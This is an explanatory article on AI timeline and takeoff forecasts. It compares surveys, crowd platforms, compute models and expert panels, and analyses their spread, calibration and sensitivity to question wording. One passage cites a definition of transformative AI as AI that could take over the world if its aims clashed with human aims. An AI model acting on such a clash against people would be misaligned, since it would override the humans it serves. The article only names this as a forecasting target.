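# Spread and calibration of published AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

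## What a timeline or takeoff forecast states

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. A takeoff forecast is an estimate of how long AI will take to go from one such level to a much higher one. AI researchers, forecasting hobbyists, economists, think tanks and the heads of AI companies all publish these forecasts. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. People disagree on how to define AGI, so a careful forecaster specifies the exact event being forecast, called the target, including its thresholds, its conditions and the rule for deciding whether it has happened.

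### A forecast is a distribution over dates

A full forecast spreads probability over many years because nobody knows the year. Suppose a forecaster, Anna, writes in 2026 about machines that can do all office work. She gives a 10% chance that they will exist by 2029, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2085. These dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of her distribution, and the 50th percentile, 2040, is her median date. The period from 2029 to 2085 is her 80% interval. A tenth of her probability falls before it, and the tenth after it includes the chance that the machines are never built. Like most such intervals, hers is lopsided, with 11 years below the median and 45 above, because the event can't happen before the forecast is made but could happen a century later.

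Suppose Boris's median is also 2040, but his 80% interval runs from 2036 to 2045. A newspaper that prints only medians will report that he and Anna agree. But their forecasts have very different implications for an official deciding what to prepare by 2030, because Anna thinks the machines could well be here by then, while Boris thinks that is very unlikely.

Real forecasts differ in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected ten as they stood around 2022. The median was 2039 for the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus and 2040 for Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known timeline model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Their 10th percentiles were also a year apart, but the crowd's 90th percentile was 2193 and Cotra's was 2077.

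Some medians are conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists give a probability that AGI arrives before 2100, then a median year assuming it does. A panelist who answers "70%" and "2050" gives a 35% chance of AGI by 2050, half of 70%, so her unconditional median is later than 2050. A headline that gives only the year would misstate her forecast.

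### The usual targets

Two targets come from a series of surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point at which the same holds for every occupation. Respondents leave aside work where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's instructions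 rule out that requirement.

Transformative AI is a forecast target defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and note that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Metaculus hosts two questions that commentators quote constantly. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system has to do four things:

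- pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can settle;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

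The harder question, about "general" AI, also has four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and a test of robotic skill.

An automated coder, a milestone from the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), is AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company. This milestone is narrower than HLMI, so a forecaster can expect it soon and still put HLMI decades away.

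A takeoff forecast states the length of time between two levels of AI capability. Metaculus shows one such question next to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the current version of the "weakly general" question. Forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. In October 2025 the crowd's median was 32.8 months, with the middle half of its probability between roughly 9 and 135 months. This length of time is separate from the date AGI arrives, so someone may expect AGI late and a fast takeoff after it, or AGI soon and a slow one.

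### Four ways to make a forecast

#### Surveys of researchers

For the 2023 round of their survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person only some of the questions, and 1,714 answers went into the HLMI forecast. Each answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the years. The others received time horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and named the probabilities.

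The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero in the present and rises smoothly towards 100%, often with a long tail. They averaged these curves, and the survey's headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that HLMI may never arrive. Averaging the curves also combines each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. If half the respondents were sure of 2035 and the other half were sure of 2090, the average curve would look like the forecast of one very uncertain person.

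The word "interval" can refer to two kinds of uncertainty. Grace and colleagues draw a confidence band around their average curve, which shows how precisely the survey estimates that average. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to a larger number of respondents, not closer agreement among them. Their paper and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round with its 352 respondents, also give ranges for individual milestones. Those ranges show how unsure the respondents were about the dates, so a larger sample would not narrow them.

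#### Crowd platforms

A Metaculus user enters a probability distribution with sliders, can revise it as often as they like, and earns points for accuracy. The platform combines the entries and shows a median with quartiles, the dates by which the crowd gives the event a 25% and a 75% chance. For Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the August 2025 copy had a median of July 2032 and quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Because quartiles enclose only half the probability, comparing them directly with another forecast's 80% interval makes the crowd look more certain than it is.

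Crowd forecasts have a precise target. Under the original rules of the "weakly general" question, a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers resolves the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Prediction markets also forecast defined outcomes, using prices, though traders have little reason to lock up money for decades.

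#### Quantitative models

In a model-based forecast, the forecaster puts numbers on the causes of progress and calculates dates from them. Many of these models use training compute, the total amount of computation that goes into producing an AI model. The best known, Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, has two parts. The first is a probability distribution over the training compute that transformative AI would need, based on reference points from biology. According to Epoch AI's summary, these range from about 10^24 operations, a low estimate of what a brain computes in a human lifetime, to about 10^52, a high estimate of all the computation in the evolution of the brain. The second part projects how much compute developers will be able to afford as hardware prices fall, algorithms improve and willingness to spend grows. If R is the compute required and C(t) is the compute within reach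 in year t, the probability that transformative AI arrives by year t is the probability that R is no greater than C(t).

Other modellers use base rates instead of modelling how AI develops. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" start from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt after n straight failures is 1/(n+2). If every year from 1956, when AI research began as a field, to 2019 counts as one failed attempt, n is 64 and the chance for the following year is 1 in 66, about 1.5%. The rule gives 50% for the first year, which is absurd for a new science, so Davidson uses a family of rules that start with a lower chance. In Epoch AI's collection, his median falls after 2100, while the biological anchors median is 2052.

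A newer family of models extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Going from one hour to 160 hours, about a month of work, takes a little over seven doublings, which is about 51 months at seven months per doubling or 29 months at four. The forecaster has to decide separately which horizon counts as the target.

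Takeoff models add a feedback loop between AI progress and AI research. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so better systems arrive sooner and then do more of the research. The model's inputs include the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency.

Modellers commonly give each input a range and have a computer draw thousands of random combinations, so the output is again a distribution. That distribution reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the model itself is right.

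#### The judgement of named people and teams

An individual can weigh models, surveys and personal experience however they like and state only the result, often with little detail. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that leaders of AI companies were saying in early 2025 that AGI was two to five years away. The review found their definition of AGI unclear, and statements like these don't include percentiles.

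Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. To include him in its table, Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the last two points. The curve gives 24% by 2030, a number Karnofsky never stated. Epoch AI warns that the fit will miss important parts of his view. It filled in other forecasters' missing values in a similar way, so the earliest and latest dates in such tables call for more caution than the medians.

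Teams usually pool individual distributions, which means combining them by a rule. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong competition records, had eight members submit dates. Epoch AI pooled them using the geometric mean of odds. If two people say 10% and 50%, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The square root of the product is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. A plain average would give 30%, so the pooled forecast depends on the rule as well as on the individual forecasts.

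Some of these teams consist of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought them together with subject experts. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones, and refined their forecasts over four stages. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, they judged long-run forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

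### Spread, stated uncertainty and calibration

Spread, stated uncertainty and calibration are easy to confuse. Spread is the distance between the central estimates of different forecasts. Stated uncertainty is the width of a single forecast's distribution, and calibration is whether such widths are right. Anna's and Boris's forecasts have the same central estimate, so their spread is zero, but her 80% interval covers 56 years and his covers nine.

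Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For intervals, the matching idea is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If someone states many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true value. If only half do, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If all of them do, the intervals are probably too wide.

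Calibration is much harder to judge here than spread or width, which anyone can read off the published figures. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but the first arrival of AGI will happen at most once. Suppose the office machines arrive in 2050. Anna's interval contains that year and Boris's does not, but this alone does not show that Boris was overconfident, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five.

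When two forecasters give ranges for exactly the same event and the ranges don't overlap, we know before the event that at least one of them will miss. This would be true if Boris said 2036 to 2045 and someone else said 2060 to 2120. Agreement between forecasters, however, doesn't show that they are right. Ten people who extend the same trend line on the same chart will arrive at nearly the same date, and they will all be wrong if the trend changes.

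## How far apart the published dates lie

Forecasters who published AI timelines in 2025 and 2026 gave median dates from 2027 to 2050. The AI Futures Project gave the earliest dates, and a large panel of experts gave the latest. The dates differ partly because the two groups forecast different milestones. The project's newest forecasts are for AI that can replace the staff of one AI company, while the panel was asked about AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

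The project's members forecast separately. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a date for the automated coder, which they define as AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November the team turned to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that they all now think this milestone will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Their extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

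In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave only slightly later dates for AGI, 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Among people with longer timelines, the philosopher Toby Ord has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims clashed with ours and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

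The table lists these forecasts with those of the surveys and the Metaculus crowd, in order of median.

| Forecaster | Published | Target | Conditions | Median | Stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 | None |
| Lifland | Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | None |
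| Kokotajlo | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (80%) |
| Hassabis | Tom's Guide, October 2026 | AGI, no exact definition | None stated | 2028 or 2029 (not stated as a median) | None |
| Halstead | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (80%) |
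| Lifland | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (80%) |
| Metaculus crowd | Metaculus, August 2025 | First general AI | None | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 (50%) |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | None stated | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80%) |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | None stated | 2045 | None |
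| AI researchers | Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | HLMI | Science continues without disruption | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AGI, by majority view of the panel | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 | None |
| Experts | Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AGI, by majority view of the panel | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (50%) |

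The three August rows for the automated coder are the easiest to compare because they share a target, a condition and an issue date. Their 10th percentiles are five months apart and their medians are 26 months apart, but Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is April 2030 and Lifland's is October 2070. All three forecasters think the automated coder could arrive in the first half of 2027, but they disagree about how likely a long delay is.

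These dates also go out of date quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was mid-2028. The Metaculus row is from August 2025 and the AI Impacts row is from 2023, so the same people may give noticeably different answers now.

The published medians probably understate how much informed people disagree, because a table like this leaves out anyone who criticises short timelines without naming a date. The technology writer Naam, for example, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than extrapolations of METR's time horizon imply, and that the gap is growing. His argument counts against the 2027 dates, but it doesn't include an alternative median.

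### The expert panel's AGI question

The two latest medians in the table come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public answering alongside them. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

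- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

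Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% removes the assumption that AGI arrives at all.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving in a later century or never. Including it makes every percentile later. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Interpolating linearly between the published points gives a median of about 2057.

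The unconditional forecast is also wider. In the conditional version, the middle half of the probability covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. In the unconditional version, it runs from about 2042 to the year when the conditional probability reaches 93.75%. Unless AGI becomes more likely per year after 2065 than it was in the 15 years before, that year is about 2076 at the earliest, so the middle half covers at least 34 years. The unconditional 90th percentile has no date in this century, because the total probability by 2100 is only 80%.

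This arithmetic is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions. Panelists who think AGI is nearly certain may also expect it early, so the institute would need to multiply each person's answers before taking a median to get the exact figure. The 2039 and 2065 quartiles appear to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty rather than how far apart the experts' medians lie.

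Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Even the author with the lowest estimate puts more probability on the next 14 months than the typical LEAP expert puts on the period up to 2039.

The definitions don't explain this gap. The project compares AI with top experts, while LEAP compares it with the 90th percentile, so the project forecasts an earlier date despite setting a higher bar for performance. LEAP's cost limit and its wait for a majority of panelists do push its dates back somewhat, and the project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project also had newer evidence. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and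 the team names this as the largest single influence on its forecast. LEAP's panelists had answered half a year before that estimate. These differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap of more than eleven years, and some of it is probably a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

### Individual doubt and disagreement

A reader who doesn't know which forecaster to trust might pick one at random and adopt that person's distribution. The law of total variance separates the reader's total uncertainty into the uncertainty each forecaster expresses and the differences between forecasters.

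Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Let T be the arrival date and I the forecaster picked at random, each with an equal chance. Then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I]).

The first term on the right is the average of the forecasters' own variances. The second is the variance of their means, which is zero if they all have the same mean. Their sum is the variance of the pooled forecast, which is the average of everyone's distributions.

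The three August forecasts of the automated coder are the best rows for a worked example. Each has a full published probability curve, but the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are enough for a rough calculation. A common shortcut puts 30% of the probability on the 10th percentile, 40% on the median and 30% on the 90th percentile. Kokotajlo's dates are about 0.4, 1.3 and 3.7 years after August 2026, so his mean wait is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 3.7, or about 1.7 years. The variance is the average squared distance of the three points from that mean, using the same weights.

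| Forecaster | Wait in years (10th, 50th, 90th percentile) | Mean wait | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.4, 1.3, 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Halstead | 0.4, 2.4, 23.4 | 8.1 | 101 |
| Lifland | 0.8, 3.4, 44.2 | 14.9 | 369 |

The three variances average about 157, and the three means have a variance of about 29. The pooled variance is therefore about 186, with 85% coming from uncertainty within the individual forecasts and 15% from disagreement between them.

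Lifland's long tail has a large effect on this result, since his variance accounts for about two thirds of the pooled total. His mean wait is almost 15 years, although his median is under three and a half. The shortcut also cuts the tails off at the 90th percentile. If any of the three thinks the automated coder may never arrive, the true variance isn't finite.

Repeating the calculation with the logarithm of the wait makes an increase from one year to two count as much as an increase from 20 to 40. If each forecast follows a bell curve on that scale, centred on its median, disagreement makes up only about 9% of the total.

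These three people work together and use the same model, so they were never likely to disagree much. Comparing Ord with Kokotajlo is a better test. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about four years away, with an 80% interval from one year to more than 25. Ord's median for transformative AI, a similar but not identical target, was about 12 years away, with an interval from three years to 100. Although Ord's median wait is three times as long, disagreement makes up no more than about 15% of their pooled variance on the logarithmic scale. People often cite Kokotajlo for short timelines, but his interval extends well past Ord's median.

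Disagreement accounts for more of the variation in a large and varied group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of calculation for LEAP's first three waves, which used a panel of 339 experts. Across the questions that let experts state their uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Those questions covered topics such as AI's share of electricity use and its scores on a mathematics benchmark, so the figures may not hold for AGI dates.

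If the LEAP experts settled their differences but each stayed as uncertain as before, about half the variance would remain. In the smaller comparisons above, most of it would. Finding out which forecaster has the best judgement would therefore help a planner less than the wide range of medians suggests.

### Which future, or what happens in it

Two economists who disagree about growth in 2050 may expect different amounts of AI progress, or they may expect the same progress and disagree about its effect on the economy. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public about economic outcomes in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and forecast each outcome both overall and assuming rapid progress. Comparing these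 answers makes it possible to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The same method would apply to AGI dates, which these forecasts do not cover.

The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios and split the total variance twice, first by scenario and then by forecaster. They explain the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth in 2030.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
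|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Averaging A's 40% and B's 10% gives the rapid scenario a pooled probability of 25%. A supplies four fifths of that probability, so the pooled mean for rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0, or 7.6%. The same calculation gives a pooled mean of 2.24% for the other scenario. The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.4. The total variance is about 6.0, so 89% of it lies between the scenarios and 11% within them.

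The second split divides each of these parts into individual doubt and disagreement. Of the 89%, 78 points come from A's and B's own doubt about which scenario will happen, and 11 points come from the different probabilities they give the scenarios. Within the scenarios, their own doubt about growth contributes 7.8 points and their disagreement about growth contributes 3.1. If A and B learned how fast AI would progress, nearly all their uncertainty would disappear.

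The real answers are very different from this. The next table shows the results for economists and AI specialists combined, as percentages of total variance. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Outcome | Doubt about the outcome within a scenario | Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | Doubt about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
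| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.1 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69.1 | 26.3 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 84.0 | 13.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 71.5 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Median household income, 2050 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 79.2 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The choice of scenario accounts for very little of the variance in the forecasts. Its largest share for any group and outcome is 7%, for the public's forecasts of growth in 2030. The experts disagree mainly about what happens within a given scenario, and in most cases each expert's own uncertainty accounts for more of the variance than that disagreement does. The clearest exception is labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2050, where disagreement within the scenarios makes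 up about half of the variance, and 62% among the AI specialists alone.

For all five outcomes in the survey, disagreement within the scenarios accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for 2050 than for 2030. For growth in 2050, it accounts for 18% of the variance among superforecasters and 31% among AI specialists.

The experts disagree about how fast AI will progress. In a shorter version of the survey, which LEAP's panel answered in February 2026, the middle half of the experts gave the rapid scenario a probability between 10% and 30%. These differences hardly affect the variance because most respondents expect rapid progress to change the economy only modestly. In the original survey, the median expert forecast growth of 3.5% in 2030 under rapid progress and 2.5% overall. Suppose rapid progress has a 15% chance and adds one percentage point to growth. It then contributes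 0.15 × 0.85 × 1², or about 0.13, to a total variance of about 2.2, which is roughly 6%. The share was 89% for the imaginary A and B because they expected growth to be several points higher.

The method also has weaknesses. It treats each forecast as a bell curve and works out the slow-or-moderate forecast from the other answers. The researchers left some people out of each calculation, including 30% of the AI specialists for unemployment in 2050. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides any difference between them.

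The small share for scenarios almost certainly doesn't apply to AGI dates. The speed of AI progress largely determines when AGI arrives, so a forecaster who believes in rapid progress can hardly put AGI in 2080. An economist with the same belief can still forecast ordinary growth, for instance because companies are slow to adopt new tools. Two people with different AGI medians therefore probably do disagree about which future to expect, even if they would make similar economic forecasts.

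## How definitions and question wording move the dates

In a survey by Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The two targets describe almost the same achievement, and both questions went to the same pool of people, but the answers are 69 years apart. That is three times the gap between the earliest and latest medians published in 2025 and 2026, which run from 2027 to 2050. If wording can move a date that far, having all forecasters answer the same question might remove part of the spread between them.

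### Two questions and two answer formats

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned participants to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labour, so nobody gave a date for both (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The full automation question drew 774 answers, fewer than half as many as the HLMI question.

The researchers also split each group at random between the survey's two answer formats. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and others gave probabilities for fixed periods. The longest fixed period was 50 years for full automation but 40 for HLMI. The 40-year period began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the researchers kept it so they could compare rounds.

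Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers of the four groups. These are the medians, before any curve fitting:

| Question | Years named for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance given for each fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

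Question format alone makes a large difference. Researchers asked for years typically put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities typically gave an even chance only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. Their headline date of 2047 gives both formats equal weight. They also found this effect in 2016 and 2022, and don't know which format is more accurate. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 12-year gap between Ord's median and the LEAP experts' median.

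The choice of question matters even more. Researchers who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years and of full automation at 70. Those who named probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two dates, because it recurs across survey rounds. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. AI Impacts collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, gives dates of 2042 and 2098, which are still 56 years apart.

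Most readers hear of only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Do the researchers contradict themselves?

The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap the "weirdest part of the whole exercise". He asks whether researchers really expect people to build AI that does everything better than they do and then leave it idle for generations. The charge of incoherence behind his question rests on three premises:

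1. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.
2. Full automation of labour therefore can't arrive later than HLMI, and a coherent person gives it at least as high a probability in every year.
3. The two groups of respondents hold the same views on average.

Random assignment ensures that the third premise holds, apart from sampling error. If every respondent were coherent and read both definitions literally, the average probability of full automation would be at least as high as the average for HLMI in every year. The survey found the reverse, so on a literal reading, some respondents would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions.

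The defence of respondents' differing forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation is that they were not really answering the same question. For example, only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so forecasts of full automation should also allow for wars and other disasters.

The instruction probably accounts for some of the gap, but a rough calculation makes it hard to believe that it accounts for most of it. When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI reached 50% in 2047, but full automation had reached only 20% by 2051. Let d be the chance of a major disruption to science by 2051. If full automation arrives no later than HLMI, its probability by 2051 should be at least (1 − d) × 50%. For the instruction to explain the full drop to 20%, d would have to be 60%, which means respondents would have to think a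 major disruption more likely than not within three decades.

Respondents may also have confused capability with deployment. Both definitions concern only feasibility, but "full automation of labour" suggests that the jobs have already gone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the question as emphasising the consequences for employment. Even the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues misread it this way, so respondents could easily have done the same. Grace and colleagues list this confusion as a possible cause, but they didn't measure how common it was.

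Scope could be another explanation for the gap between the answers. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents may also take "every" more literally in one question than in the other. In an older survey, forecasts depended heavily on the last few per cent of tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave an even chance of 90% automation within 25 years and of 99% within 50. Someone who took "every task" to mean nearly every task, and "all occupations" to mean all of them, could therefore give dates decades apart without contradiction.

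The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the full automation question, respondents forecast when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. These AI researchers most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), which are much like their own, followed by jobs in the sciences (77). Unlike the HLMI group, they had just thought about an occupation they considered hard to automate when they gave their date for full automation. This may have made their answer more considered, or it may have pushed their date too far into the future.

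Adamczewski found that the probabilities of full automation for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. The two clusters could come from different readings of the question or from disagreement about the future.

The groups were randomised, so the difference in questions caused the gap. But the wording, the instruction about disruption and the preliminary questions always varied together, so the design can't show how much each contributed to the 69 years. To separate them, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by dropping the preliminary questions for half of the full automation group. They could also put both questions to the same people and ask anyone whose answers are far apart to explain why. Until someone runs such tests, it remains possible that people's answers are incoherent, but this is unproven.

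Neither 2047 nor 2116 alone represents the view of AI researchers. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He recommends merging the two sets of answers, and his preferred method gives a median of 2073. That date makes sense if the questions are two wordings of one target, but if respondents took them to be different targets, it is not a forecast of either.

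### Capability, deployment and conditions

Outside the AI Impacts surveys, forecasters often mix capability and deployment without noticing. LEAP's experts have forecast both. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Murphy and colleagues report that in the panel's 2025 surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Quoted alone, the first forecast seems to imply far more change than the second, but the two are compatible, because a model can complete day-long programming tasks while most people still do most of their work without generative AI.

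The assumptions behind a forecast also shift its dates. The LEAP experts' median is 2050 assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and roughly 2057 without that assumption. For their August 2026 forecasts of the automated coder, Lifland and colleagues assumed that progress would be as fast as technically feasible, which excludes futures where governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

Assuming no slowdown changes a forecast more when the forecaster thinks a slowdown is likely. Suppose a forecaster gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2029. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. A colleague who publishes an unconditional 35% would look more sceptical than she does, although their unconditional probabilities are the same.

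### Panel votes and published criteria

Forecasters also need a rule for deciding when the event has happened. Metaculus publishes a list of tests for its questions on general AI, while LEAP's AGI question depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Published tests are easier to check, but a system could pass them all and still fail at ordinary office work. A panel can judge the whole system but may take time to agree, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks her colleagues will need three years to accept it should answer 2043.

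The Metaculus crowd's median is 2032 and the LEAP experts' is 2050, and the different rules don't obviously explain the gap. LEAP sets a higher bar for professional work but leaves out physical work, while Metaculus requires a test of robotic skill.

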